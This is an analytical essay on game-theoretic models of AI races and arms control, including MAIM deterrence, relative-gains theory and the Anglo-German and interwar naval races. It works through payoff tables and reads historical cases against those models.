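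In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat could work. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Another is that intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to prevent the strike.

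The objection about a threshold is especially damaging, because a deterrent works only if restraint brings safety. Suppose a state that held back still faced a 25 per cent chance of mistaken sabotage, which would lower its payoff by 4. Its expected payoff from restraint would fall from 3 to 2, so it would have less to lose by racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors call for transparency and inspection, which could reduce such mistakes, but inspectors would also learn where a project was most vulnerable.

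Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, to which its supporters compare it. Stability in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat to attack first. Hardening missiles therefore strengthened nuclear deterrence, but hardening data centres would weaken the threat of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence and predicts that it would slow both sides down. But it warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

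Sabotage might also be attractive against a rival that was not racing for dominance. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models the United States and China as playing a single prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In MAIM, by contrast, sabotage is supposed to be the punishment for a breach. That description is right only if a state would leave a restrained rival's AI industry alone. If the state would gain by damaging that industry anyway, its threat gives the rival no reason to hold back.

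Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes to the model, each of which makes the competition worse. Repeated play usually favours restraint, but it might do the opposite in an AI race if an early advantage made later advantages easier to win, because a state that got far enough ahead could escape retaliation. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes accumulating risks that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control.

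### Surviving a rival's lead, or sharing the gains

A state could prepare for a rival's AI project to succeed instead of threatening it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Mazarr proposes similar measures, together with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

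These measures raise S, much as survivable missiles do, but only if a state can survive falling behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that it cannot. In that model, the first state to build AGI it can control dominates its rival in every domain, so the loser has no equivalent of a second strike. If the first state to build AGI fails to control it, its rival shares in the disaster. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that gives one state absolute dominance. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could be unworkable in some cases. If they are right, T is lower and S higher than the model assumes.

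But resilience would not necessarily slow the race. Frelinger and Mueller do not aim to restrict the pace of AI development, and Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Their proposals make a rival's lead less frightening, but a government that preferred leading to mutual restraint would still race.

Sharing the benefits of advanced AI could change that preference by raising R. States that kept to a limit might share new medicines, for example, or access to models that the limit allowed. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the shared benefits would have to be worth more than 2 to each state, and a state that broke the limit would have to lose them. Otherwise T would rise by as much as R, and the state would be as tempted to cheat as before.

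Jervis points out that a state can gain even from a benefit that goes entirely to its rival, because the rival then has more reason to cooperate, as long as the benefit does not make the rival more of a threat later. Medicines meet this condition more easily than advanced chips, which the rival could use to train the system the agreement forbids.

A state might also promise to share the benefits of superintelligence if it built the system first. This would raise S, since losing the race would be less disastrous. But if superintelligence gave the winner the dominance its rivals fear, nobody could force the winner to keep the promise. Benefits that states exchange while they are both refraining from racing are more credible, because either side can stop providing them as soon as it discovers a breach.

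## When states care about relative gains

A government that shares medicines or computing power with a rival in return for restraint may leave both countries better off, yet help the rival more than itself. Joseph Grieco holds that states often refuse such bargains, even when they would gain a great deal. His *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) criticises Axelrod, Stein and other theorists of cooperation for assuming that states look only at their own payoffs. Grieco builds on Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states offered a joint gain have to ask "Who will gain more?" Waltz warned that if one state gets twice as much as the other, it may use the difference to damage or destroy its partner.

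### Subtracting the rival's payoff

Grieco turned this idea into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reproduces and criticises. Let V be a state's own payoff, W its partner's, and k its sensitivity to the gap between them. The state values the outcome at

V − k(W − V) = (1 + k)V − kW.

Dividing by 1 + k leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged and gives V − rW, where r = k/(1 + k). The weight r is 0 for a state that ignores its rival's payoff and approaches 1 as k grows. When k is 1, r is 0.5.

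V and W have to measure how much each state has of something, such as wealth or military power, before accounting for its concern about the other's share. They also have to be on the same scale, which the payoffs in the basic games don't.

| Outcome | Own payoff | Value after subtracting r times the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Arming alone | T | T − rS |
| Mutual restraint | R | (1 − r)R |
| Mutual arming | P | (1 − r)P |
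| Holding back alone | S | S − rT |

In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a state that subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own still values arming alone at 3, because the rival gets 0, but values mutual restraint at only 4 − 4r. Once r passes 0.25, each state prefers arming alone to mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| r | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
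|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Stag hunt | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | −0.3 | Stag hunt | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | Stag hunt | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |

Restraint becomes fragile well before the game stops being a stag hunt. At r = 0.2, a state would have to be 92 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The game changes at r = (R − T)/(R − S), so the payoffs determine how much concern for relative gains it takes. With the payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0 that Katzke and Futerman used for superintelligence, the game would change only at r = 0.8.

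The prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 is more durable. Mutual restraint gives each side 3 − 3r and mutual arming gives 1 − r, so both prefer restraint as long as r is below 1. But as r rises, the immediate gain from cheating grows relative to the later loss. In repeated play, the minimum discount factor that sustains restraint rises from 0.5 when r is 0 to 0.78 when r is 0.5 and 0.92 when r is 0.8. When r is 1, the four payoffs are 5, 0, 0 and −5. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so no agreement can help both.

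### Agreements with unequal gains

Deadlock can arise at a much lower r if the agreement favours one side. Suppose mutual arming would give A and B 1 each, while a missile limit would give A 2 and B 4. A gains 1 from the limit and B gains 3, so A wants it only if 1 is greater than 3r, or r is below one third. At an r of 0.5, A values arming alone at 5, mutual arming at 0.5, mutual restraint at 0 and holding back alone at −2.5. This is the deadlock ranking, so better inspection would not persuade A to accept the limit. B still has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and may be baffled that A rejects a treaty that would double A's own payoff.

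B could save the treaty by transferring part of its gain to A. With r at 0.5, slightly more than a third of a unit would be enough for A to sign. As long as r is below 1 and the two sides can divide the gains as they like, some division suits both, so they are deadlocked over the terms of a limit, not over whether to have one. Grieco gives examples of such transfers from economic cooperation. Italy and Ireland received subsidies for joining the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. Safety is harder to transfer than money, but B could accept a lower ceiling on its own missiles.

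Lieshout objects that Grieco's formula does not match his description of how states behave. Grieco writes that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit an arrangement that gives its partners relatively more. But under his formula, if k were 0.7, a state that expected 25 from a deal while its partner expected 60 would value the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5. It would accept, even though the gap is larger than its own gain. Lieshout also complains that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. The missile example avoids this problem by comparing the treaty with mutual arming.

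The formula also fits awkwardly with Grieco's account of motives. He calls states "defensive positionalists", who fear that others will get ahead, and denies that all of them want a lead. Yet under the formula, a state gains as much from being ahead as it loses from being behind. If only a gap in the rival's favour counted, the stag hunt above would remain a stag hunt however large k became, because arming alone would still be worth 3 and mutual restraint 4. The trust threshold would rise, to 0.83 when k is 1, and A would still reject the lopsided missile limit once k passed 0.5. Fear of falling behind can therefore lead a state to reject an unequal treaty, but a state would break an equal one only if it had some desire for a lead.

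### Two states and many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. He finds that this concern matters much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and even less when there are more than two competitors.

Whether a state accepts a deal can depend on how many other states there are. Suppose A compares its own gain with the average gain of all other states, and considers a deal that brings it 1 and B 3. If A and B are the only states, A refuses once r exceeds one third. With a third state that gains nothing, the average gain of the others is 1.5, and A refuses only if r exceeds two thirds. With a fourth state that also gains nothing, the average falls to 1, and A would sign at any r below 1. Third parties can also make a deal attractive to states that care only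 about their relative position. If A and B each gain 2 and C gains nothing, A and B keep their positions relative to each other and both gain on C.

In a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that the relative-gains effect weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. This result is only limited reassurance for arms control. A government that fears one rival above all others will give that rival's gains more weight than those of other states, and the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were close to the two-state case in which Snidal finds the effect strong.

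### Gains that can become weapons

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, drops the weight r. The states in his model care only about their own results, but a rival may turn its gains into military force and attack. This danger makes them worry about the gap in gains, so how much they worry depends on how costly war is.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and a trade deal would bring A 1 and B 3. If B invested its extra gain in arms, it would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war in which the victor takes 10 from the loser. On average it would gain 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, before counting the cost of fighting. If a war would cost B 5, it won't attack, and A can accept the deal even though B gets more. If a war would cost B only 1, it will attack. A would then lose at least 2 on average in exchange for the 1 it gained from trade, so it refuses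 the deal. An observer would conclude that A ignored relative gains in the first case and cared about them intensely in the second, although A wanted the same things in both.

If Powell is right, states can lower r without changing anyone's character, by making conquest more damaging to the conqueror. Nuclear powers should then worry less about each other's gains than the great powers of 1914 did. But Washington and Moscow kept arguing over numerical balance for years after each could have survived an attack and retaliated. One reason may be that arms influence other disputes, as they do in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. In that model, states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only until they reach a "war constraint", the point beyond which further limits would tempt one of them to attack.

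Grieco thought Powell's model constructive but incomplete, since states may care about gaps in gains for other reasons. Prestige is an obvious one, and a higher cost of war would not make states care less about it.

### Quarrels over shares

Grieco's evidence comes mostly from economic dealings among friendly states. He cites studies suggesting that Europe's plan for monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were bearing too much of the burden and West Germany was gaining too much. He adds that Norway came to accept Nordic trade cooperation in the late 1960s as it grew less worried about its share of the gains relative to Sweden's. Grieco regards rich Western economies as a hard test for his theory, because it is built on fear of war and should do worst among states that hardly fear one another. He says his opponents should test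 their own theory on military dealings between East and West.

These quarrels do not establish that anyone cared about the gap itself. A government that only wants to pay less will also complain that it pays too much, and one that wants a bigger share will naturally point out that its partner's is larger. Miller (2024) goes further in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, arguing that dividing any good is inherently relative. When China and India reaffirmed their existing border arrangements in 1993, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, even if goodwill followed.

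Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that ordinary bargaining can also hold up an arms agreement for a long time. Concern for the future makes states keep an agreement, but it also gives them a reason to hold out for better terms, which they will live with for years. Suppose a state loses 2 by delaying a year but is certain to gain an extra 1 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the extra gains are worth 9 today and the state should wait, while with a discount factor of 0.5 they are worth 1 and it should sign. Fearon thinks this kind of bargaining may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation do.

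A better test is whether a state will accept a smaller gain to reduce its rival's. Suppose A can choose between a treaty that gives it 3 and B 5, and another that gives it 2.9 and B 3. A state that cared only about its own payoff would take the first. One that chose the second would be giving up 0.1 to reduce B's payoff by 2, which implies an r above 0.05. Even this choice is ambiguous if A hopes to look tough in the next negotiation. The quarrels over battleship ratios between the world wars are ambiguous for the same reason.

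### A formula for AI rivalry

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the weighted formula to competition in AI. They measure a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, and call ψ the rivalry coefficient. Alignment work, which keeps a system's behaviour in line with what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses for safety therefore falls behind if its rival doesn't pause, and each is driven towards the least safety it can get away with. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, but they only sketch the argument and leave the full treatment to a later version.

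The formula as written doesn't generally produce that game. Suppose a country reaches a capability of 10 by racing and 6 by pausing.

| ψ | Race alone (T) | Both pause (R) | Both race (P) | Pause alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | Zero-sum |
| 1.5 | 1 | −3 | −5 | −9 | Prisoner's dilemma |

If ψ is below 1, each country values its own extra capability more than it minds its rival's. Both therefore prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, which requires ψ to be above 1. This happens because the formula has no term for safety. Catalini and colleagues clearly think a race is dangerous for everyone, but governments that pursued only security as the formula defines it would have no reason to negotiate when ψ is below 1.

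Adding the risk of a disaster to the payoffs restores the prisoner's dilemma. With ψ still at 0.5, if this risk lowers each country's payoff by 1.5 when one of them races and by 3 when both do, the payoffs are T = 5.5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = −0.5. If the reductions were 5 and 6 instead, the payoffs would be T = 2, R = 3, P = −1 and S = −4, a stag hunt. Which game the countries face thus depends on how governments rate the shared danger, which a formula about relative capability leaves out.

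### When a lead brings security

A lead in capability is a good measure of security if the leader can turn it into force or leverage and the weaker side has no other protection. Extra warheads stopped adding much security once submarines could survive an attack, and the same may be true of extra AI capability.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats a lead as a means instead of an end. In its model of a possible moratorium on superintelligence, a lead raises a country's chance of winning the race, and a separate quantity, W, sets how much the winner's advantage is worth. A country that wins safely gets 1 and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. If a lead gives a country a 73 per cent chance of winning, its expected payoff exceeds its rival's by 0.46 when W is 1, but by only 0.09 when W is 0.2. Two governments that agree about who is ahead could therefore disagree by a factor of five about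 how much the lead matters.

A single scale of capability may also fail to distinguish attack from defence. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that one model may be slightly better at finding software vulnerabilities, which helps attackers, while another is better at writing patches or detecting intruders. Security depends on how these abilities interact, and a country could trail in general capability yet be well defended.

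*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, expresses this as the ratio of the attacker's marginal effectiveness to the defender's. If the ratio is 0.5, a unit of defensive AI reduces insecurity by as much as two units of offensive AI increase it. The ratio plays the same role as ψ, but it isn't constant. In the model, the defender's investment makes further investment by the attacker more effective, so a defender that starts with the advantage can lose it as both sides spend more.

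More capability can even make a country less safe. Catalini and colleagues themselves say that a race widens the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check. If a system then causes a disaster at home, the formula would still count its capability as a gain in security.

Governments also have some choice in how they judge their position. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, assumes that a country's AI power depends on its total computing capability. It suggests that arms races might follow if decision-makers focus on their adversaries' relative power. A government that judged its position by whether it could withstand a cyberattack would have less reason to match every data centre its rival built.

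## Naval races before 1914 and between the wars

Historians can test claims about what each side wanted in two older battleship races because the governments involved have since opened their private papers. Britain and Germany raced from 1898 and never agreed on a limit. The United States, Britain and Japan began a costlier race after the First World War and stopped it by treaty in 1922, but Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

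### Tirpitz's plan and Fisher's answer

In 1898, the German parliament passed a law for a fleet of 19 battleships, and in 1900 it doubled the number to 38. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, aimed for two German capital ships (battleships and, later, battle cruisers) for every three British ones, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker, 2015). Under his "risk theory", Britain would not dare to fight a fleet that could damage the Royal Navy enough to leave it weaker than the fleets of France and Russia. Germany could then use its fleet in peacetime to make Britain accept it as an equal world power.

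The theory assumed that Britain would keep its other enemies. But Japan destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1904 and 1905, and Britain settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Tirpitz also assumed that he could compete cheaply. Drawing on Admiralty records, Matthew Seligmann explains in a chapter of Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson's *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016) that Tirpitz wanted to compete only in the number of battleships. Tirpitz planned to save money by building smaller ships with lighter guns and crewing them with conscripts.

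Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the professional head of the Royal Navy in 1904, wanted every new class of battleship to surpass the last. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, was larger, faster and more heavily armed than any earlier battleship. The class before *Dreadnought* had cost about £1.5 million a ship, and the *Queen Elizabeth*, eight years after *Dreadnought*, cost £3 million. Fisher reasoned that Britain could risk making its own fleet obsolete because British shipyards could build replacements faster than foreign ones.

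The Admiralty therefore had deadlock preferences over any limit on the size of ships and guns. When campaigners proposed such a limit before the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Admiralty circulated fifteen pages of objections. Tirpitz privately asked about the same limit in 1908, and Fisher refused. Germany would have gained from it, since larger ships were ruining Tirpitz's budget and needed deeper harbours than Germany had. Britain did want a limit on the number of ships, which Germany resisted.

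### The scare of 1909 and the Haldane mission

The Liberal government that took office in Britain in December 1905 at first cut naval construction. Its predecessor had planned four large armoured ships a year, but the Liberals ordered three in 1906, three in 1907 and two in 1908. Germany meanwhile moved from three a year under its 1906 law to four under its 1908 law. If German leaders had armed only from fear, as in a stag hunt, the British cuts should have made them less eager to build. This evidence is inconclusive, because Britain kept a large lead and its new ships were dreadnoughts. Seligmann also describes a genuine fear in Germany that the Royal Navy would attack without warning, and four fewer British ships over three years would have done little to ease it.

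By early 1909, British ministers suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its laws provided. They warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and Britain ordered eight in a single year. Germany had only nine that spring. The mistake enlarged the British programme, but it did not start the race, since Germany had openly committed to four ships a year.

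In early 1912, Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, and David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, proposed sending the financier Sir Ernest Cassel to Berlin, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). Cassel returned with a friendly letter from the Kaiser, and Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February. By then, Germany was preparing a new navy law that added three battleships and 15,000 men. Seligmann finds that the extra men alarmed the Admiralty more than the ships, because they would keep about four fifths of the German fleet ready for war all year. An agreement that limited only the number of battleships would not have addressed this threat.

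The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war it had not started. Britain offered only a promise not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The talks failed and the navy law passed.

In March 1912, Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither Britain nor Germany would begin new capital ships. If Germany did not build its three, he said, Britain would not build its five. Like Kennedy's testing pledge half a century later, the offer was public and conditional on the other side's conduct. Churchill repeated it in 1913. The Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies, and many in Britain opposed the idea too.

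Bönker dismisses naval holidays as propaganda. Maurer (2014), in *Averting the Great War?*, sees them as a remarkable attempt to halt the competition. The International Churchill Society (2015) cites a report by Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, that Churchill was entirely serious. Churchill could have been sincere even though his offer suited Britain. A pause would have saved money and preserved the British lead, which Tirpitz had built his fleet to reduce.

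### Did Germany prefer the race?

Any limit that Britain would accept left Germany with the smaller fleet. Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, attributes the failure to agree on a limit to incompatible aims, since British leaders wanted to eliminate the German naval threat and Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet. On this reading, Germany had Deadlock preferences about a naval limit alone, but might have accepted one in return for British neutrality.

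Suppose Germany valued a naval limit at 1 less than the race, and a British promise of neutrality at 3. Germany would then sign only if it got the promise. Suppose also that Britain valued the limit at 2 more than the race, but that the promise would leave it 4 worse off, because Germany could then defeat France and dominate Europe. Britain would sign only without the promise, so no version of the deal would satisfy both. Linking issues can break a deadlock, but not if the added concession harms one side more than the limit benefits it.

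Van Evera (1985), in *Why Cooperation Failed in 1914*, blames misperception instead. He argues that Europeans overestimated their neighbours' hostility, the value of empire and their own ability to intimidate opponents, and that these beliefs worsened the payoffs and ruled out tit-for-tat. His argument covers the origins of the war as a whole, but some of his evidence concerns the fleet. In February 1914, the German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, said that Germany had not built its fleet in vain, and that the British would have to ask themselves whether protecting France was safe. Bethmann Hollweg later admitted that he had thought Germany could frighten Britain into abandoning its traditional defence of the European balance of power.

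The two readings are compatible if German leaders preferred the race because they were wrong about what it would achieve. A government that expects its fleet to secure British neutrality will prefer mutual building to a limit that keeps it in second place. Reassurance may correct a mistake about the rival's motives, but it cannot correct a mistake about the results of racing. In that case, the government may have to start losing before it changes its mind.

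Something like this seems to have happened. After 1912, the German government gave priority to the army and refused Tirpitz the money for another naval expansion. In February 1913, Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones, although Britain had promised nothing in return. When war broke out, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, slightly fewer than that ratio allowed.

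It is also unclear whose preferences should count as Germany's. Bönker notes that successive chancellors and most of the civilian foreign policy elite wanted an understanding with Britain, but that Tirpitz could block one. The Deadlock preferences may have been those of Tirpitz and his supporters more than those of the government as a whole.

British preferences were divided too. The Cabinet wanted to keep Britain's naval superiority at a lower cost, so it probably preferred a limit to the race. But Rear Admiral Sir Edmond Slade, a former director of naval intelligence, worried that Germany might stop concentrating on battleships and arm merchant ships to attack British trade worldwide. Seligmann argues that the Admiralty found the battleship race easy to manage and would have had much more trouble with commerce raiders. Someone who shared Slade's fear could reasonably have preferred that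 Germany keep building battleships.

Kydd's model, in which a race reveals which side is richer and the weaker side then gives way, fits the naval competition well up to 1912. Samuel Huntington's list of arms races that did not end in war, which Downs and colleagues reproduce, includes this one, ending in 1912. But Tirpitz did not respond to defeat as the model predicts. According to Seligmann, he had argued for peace while his fleet was growing, and became willing to risk war once he knew that the balance would only get worse. Historians disagree about how much the race contributed to the war. Bönker thinks that it fostered hostility without causing the decision to fight, while 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* holds that it directly helped to draw Britain in.

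### The Washington Treaty and the Pacific bases

Naval competition continued after Germany's defeat removed its fleet. In 1916, the United States had begun a programme that grew to ten battleships and six battle cruisers, and Japan expanded its plans to keep up. By November 1921, the United States had laid down 15 new capital ships, while Japan had begun or ordered 14 and Britain eight. Many were to displace more than 40,000 tons, over twice as much as the original *Dreadnought*.

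In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building at once and scrap 66 capital ships, some old and some unfinished. The treaty of February 1922 largely followed his plan. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which made the ratio among the three largest navies 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, the powers would begin no new capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace old ships on a fixed timetable, but no replacement could exceed 35,000 tons.

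Japan's navy had long believed it needed a fleet at least 70 per cent the size of the American one, but the treaty allowed it 60 per cent. In return, the United States agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or on Guam, and Britain accepted the same restriction for Hong Kong. Japan accepted it for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several groups of smaller islands. The clause did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

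The ban on new bases mattered because a fleet far from home needs fuel, repairs and shelter. If a fleet lost 10 per cent of its fighting strength for every thousand miles from its base, an American fleet off Japan would be much weaker operating from California, about 5,000 miles away, than from Guam, about 1,500 miles away.

| Where the fleets fight | American strength | Japanese strength |
|---|---|---|
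| Near Japan, with the American fleet based in California | 2.5 | 3 |
| Near Japan, with the American fleet based on Guam | 4.25 | 3 |
| Near California, with the Japanese fleet based in Japan | 5 | 1.5 |

If the United States has no base on Guam, each fleet is stronger in its own waters. With a base there, the American fleet would be stronger near Japan even if Japan had the 70 per cent it wanted, a strength of 3.5. On these assumptions, the clause helped Japan more than the extra ships would have. In Jervis's terms, the ban reduced what each side could gain by attacking and what each could lose by trusting the other. A state that broke it would also need years to build a major base, which would give its rival time to respond. However, the ban meant that the United States could no longer easily defend the Philippines.

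### Three explanations for Washington

One explanation is that the treaty solved a prisoner's dilemma. Each navy wanted its new ships whatever the others did, and each building programme encouraged the next. Joseph Maiolo, who covers the period between the wars in Mahnken and colleagues' book, notes that the ten-year pause and the replacement timetable fit the repeated game because they made the other side's next moves more predictable.

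Another possibility is that the powers would have stopped building anyway. Japan was spending 31.6 per cent of its national budget on naval arms in 1921, which it could not sustain. Lloyd George, by then prime minister, thought a naval race would end in "bankruptcy or war", and President Harding wanted lower taxes. But Britain had ordered new ships despite its shortage of money, because the United States and Japan were building. It may therefore have been willing to stop only if they did too.

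The stag hunt predicts conditional restraint and probably fits the political leaders best. Harding did not want to exploit other countries' restraint. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, understood that the United States could outbuild Japan by a much wider margin than 5 to 3 and that the treaty would prevent it from doing so. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's telegrams, so Hughes knew in advance that Japan would settle for 60 per cent. Many naval officers in all three countries would have kept building regardless of what their rivals did, but Hughes, Kato and Lloyd George overruled them, which made the treaty possible.

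The fortification clause may have required less of the United States than it seemed, because Congress might never have fortified Guam anyway. In 1939, more than two years after the clause lapsed, the House of Representatives still refused to pay for improvements to the island's harbour. But Japan could not have known that in 1922, so the promise still reassured it.

### Cruisers at Geneva and London

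The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. By the spring of 1926, Britain had nine of these heavy cruisers built or under construction, Japan had eight, and France and Italy had two each. This suggests that at least some powers would also have kept building battleships without a treaty, though Maiolo attributes much of the construction to the need to replace old ships and keep shipyards in business.

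The United States had not started any. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should have built regardless of what its rivals did, but Congress was unwilling to pay. That restraint may have made an agreement harder to reach, because the United States had much less to trade than in 1921, when Hughes could offer to scrap ships already under construction.

In the summer of 1927, American, British and Japanese delegates in Geneva agreed on limits for destroyers and submarines but not for cruisers. Britain, which had long trade routes to protect and planned to have 70 cruisers, wanted a cap on heavy cruisers and freedom to build light ones. The Americans, who needed ships that could cross the Pacific, proposed 45 cruisers for each navy, 25 of them heavy. Both governments wanted a limit, but each proposed one that suited its own geography. After the talks failed, Congress authorised 15 more heavy cruisers.

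Three years later, a new president, Herbert Hoover, and a new prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, settled the dispute against the advice of their admirals. The London Treaty of 1930 allowed 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It limited Japan's combined tonnage of cruisers and destroyers to about 70 per cent of the American total. The treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

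Each year that Britain complied with the naval limits made it more dependent on other countries' compliance, an effect that the simple repeated game leaves out. With few orders for warships and a worldwide depression, Britain lost half its capacity to build them between 1929 and 1935. According to Maiolo, it would only be able to replace old ships until about 1941, so it could not quickly outbuild a rival that broke the limits.

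### Japan leaves the treaties

The Washington ratio had divided the Japanese navy from the start. Kato Tomosaburo thought it protected Japan from a race it would lose. Admiral Kato Kanji, who later became chief of the naval staff, thought it let Britain and the United States stop Japan from expanding in China. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931 and naval officers murdered the prime minister in 1932, civilian politicians lost much of their control over policy. Between 1933 and 1935, opponents of the treaties took over the top posts in the navy.

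In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. At a second London conference a year later, it demanded the same upper limit on total tonnage as Britain and the United States, with each country free to divide its tonnage among types of ship. The other two refused, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

By then, Japan preferred a race to another treaty based on the 5:5:3 ratio, so its preferences over that limit were those of Deadlock. American and British officials expected Japan to give in once its leaders saw that they could not outbuild the two countries together. But the threat of a race gave Japan's new naval leaders no reason to sign a treaty they liked even less.

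Japan might still have accepted a treaty that gave it parity. But the United States and Britain preferred a race to parity, since an equal Japanese fleet, with only one ocean to defend, would have dominated the western Pacific. Japan's exit from the Washington Treaty ended the ban on American bases there, and a Japanese government that mainly feared attack would have been reluctant to lose that protection. The navy instead put its hopes in the *Yamato*-class battleships, which were to displace 70,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. It began building the first in November 1937, and its planners expected the class to take Japan from inferiority to absolute superiority over the American fleet in a single step.

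### Costs, rank and domestic politics

Costs alone do not explain why one race ended in a treaty and the other did not. Germany's naval budget rose by 105 per cent between 1905 and 1914, while Britain's rose by about a third over roughly the same period. Germany in 1908 and Japan in 1921 both faced richer rivals that could outbuild them. Kato Tomosaburo recognised this and accepted a limit, whereas Tirpitz kept building for several more years. Japan's economic position was no stronger in the mid-1930s, when Kato Kanji's followers chose to race, but they expected more from racing than Kato Tomosaburo had.

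In both rivalries, states cared about rank as well as relative gains in military power. In 1922 Britain gave the United States equality on paper, which it would never have offered Germany, whose fleet lay just across the North Sea. Some Japanese officers considered a 60 per cent ratio enough to deter an attack, while others found it humiliating. British diplomats and admirals concluded that the ratios caused resentment. At the second London conference, they proposed replacing the ratios with limits on the size and guns of each type of ship and advance notice of building plans. With Britain's shipyards now weak, Fisher's successors wanted the size limits he had rejected when the yards were strong.

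The negotiations succeeded in 1922 and 1930, when political leaders could overrule their naval advisers, and failed in 1912, 1927 and 1936, when naval leaders had more influence over at least one government. There were other obstacles too. In 1912, for example, Britain would have refused to promise neutrality even if Tirpitz had lost his veto.

In June 1935, Hitler's government agreed to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, about half the proportion Tirpitz had wanted, and did not ask Britain to promise neutrality. But the head of the German navy, Admiral Erich Raeder, could not expect to build more than that before about 1940, so the limit barely restricted him. Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939.

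## Restraint that needs many participants

In a race between two states, each faces only one rival. The naval treaties between the world wars needed at least three navies to hold back at once, and a limit on advanced AI might need half a dozen companies to do so. With this many participants, each has to judge how many others will hold back and how many are enough.

### Tipping points

Thomas Schelling studied such choices in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Professional hockey players at the time went without helmets because other players did, although many would have welcomed a league rule that made everyone wear one. Schelling plotted the payoff from each of two actions against the number of other people who chose one of them. The better choice changes where the two lines cross.

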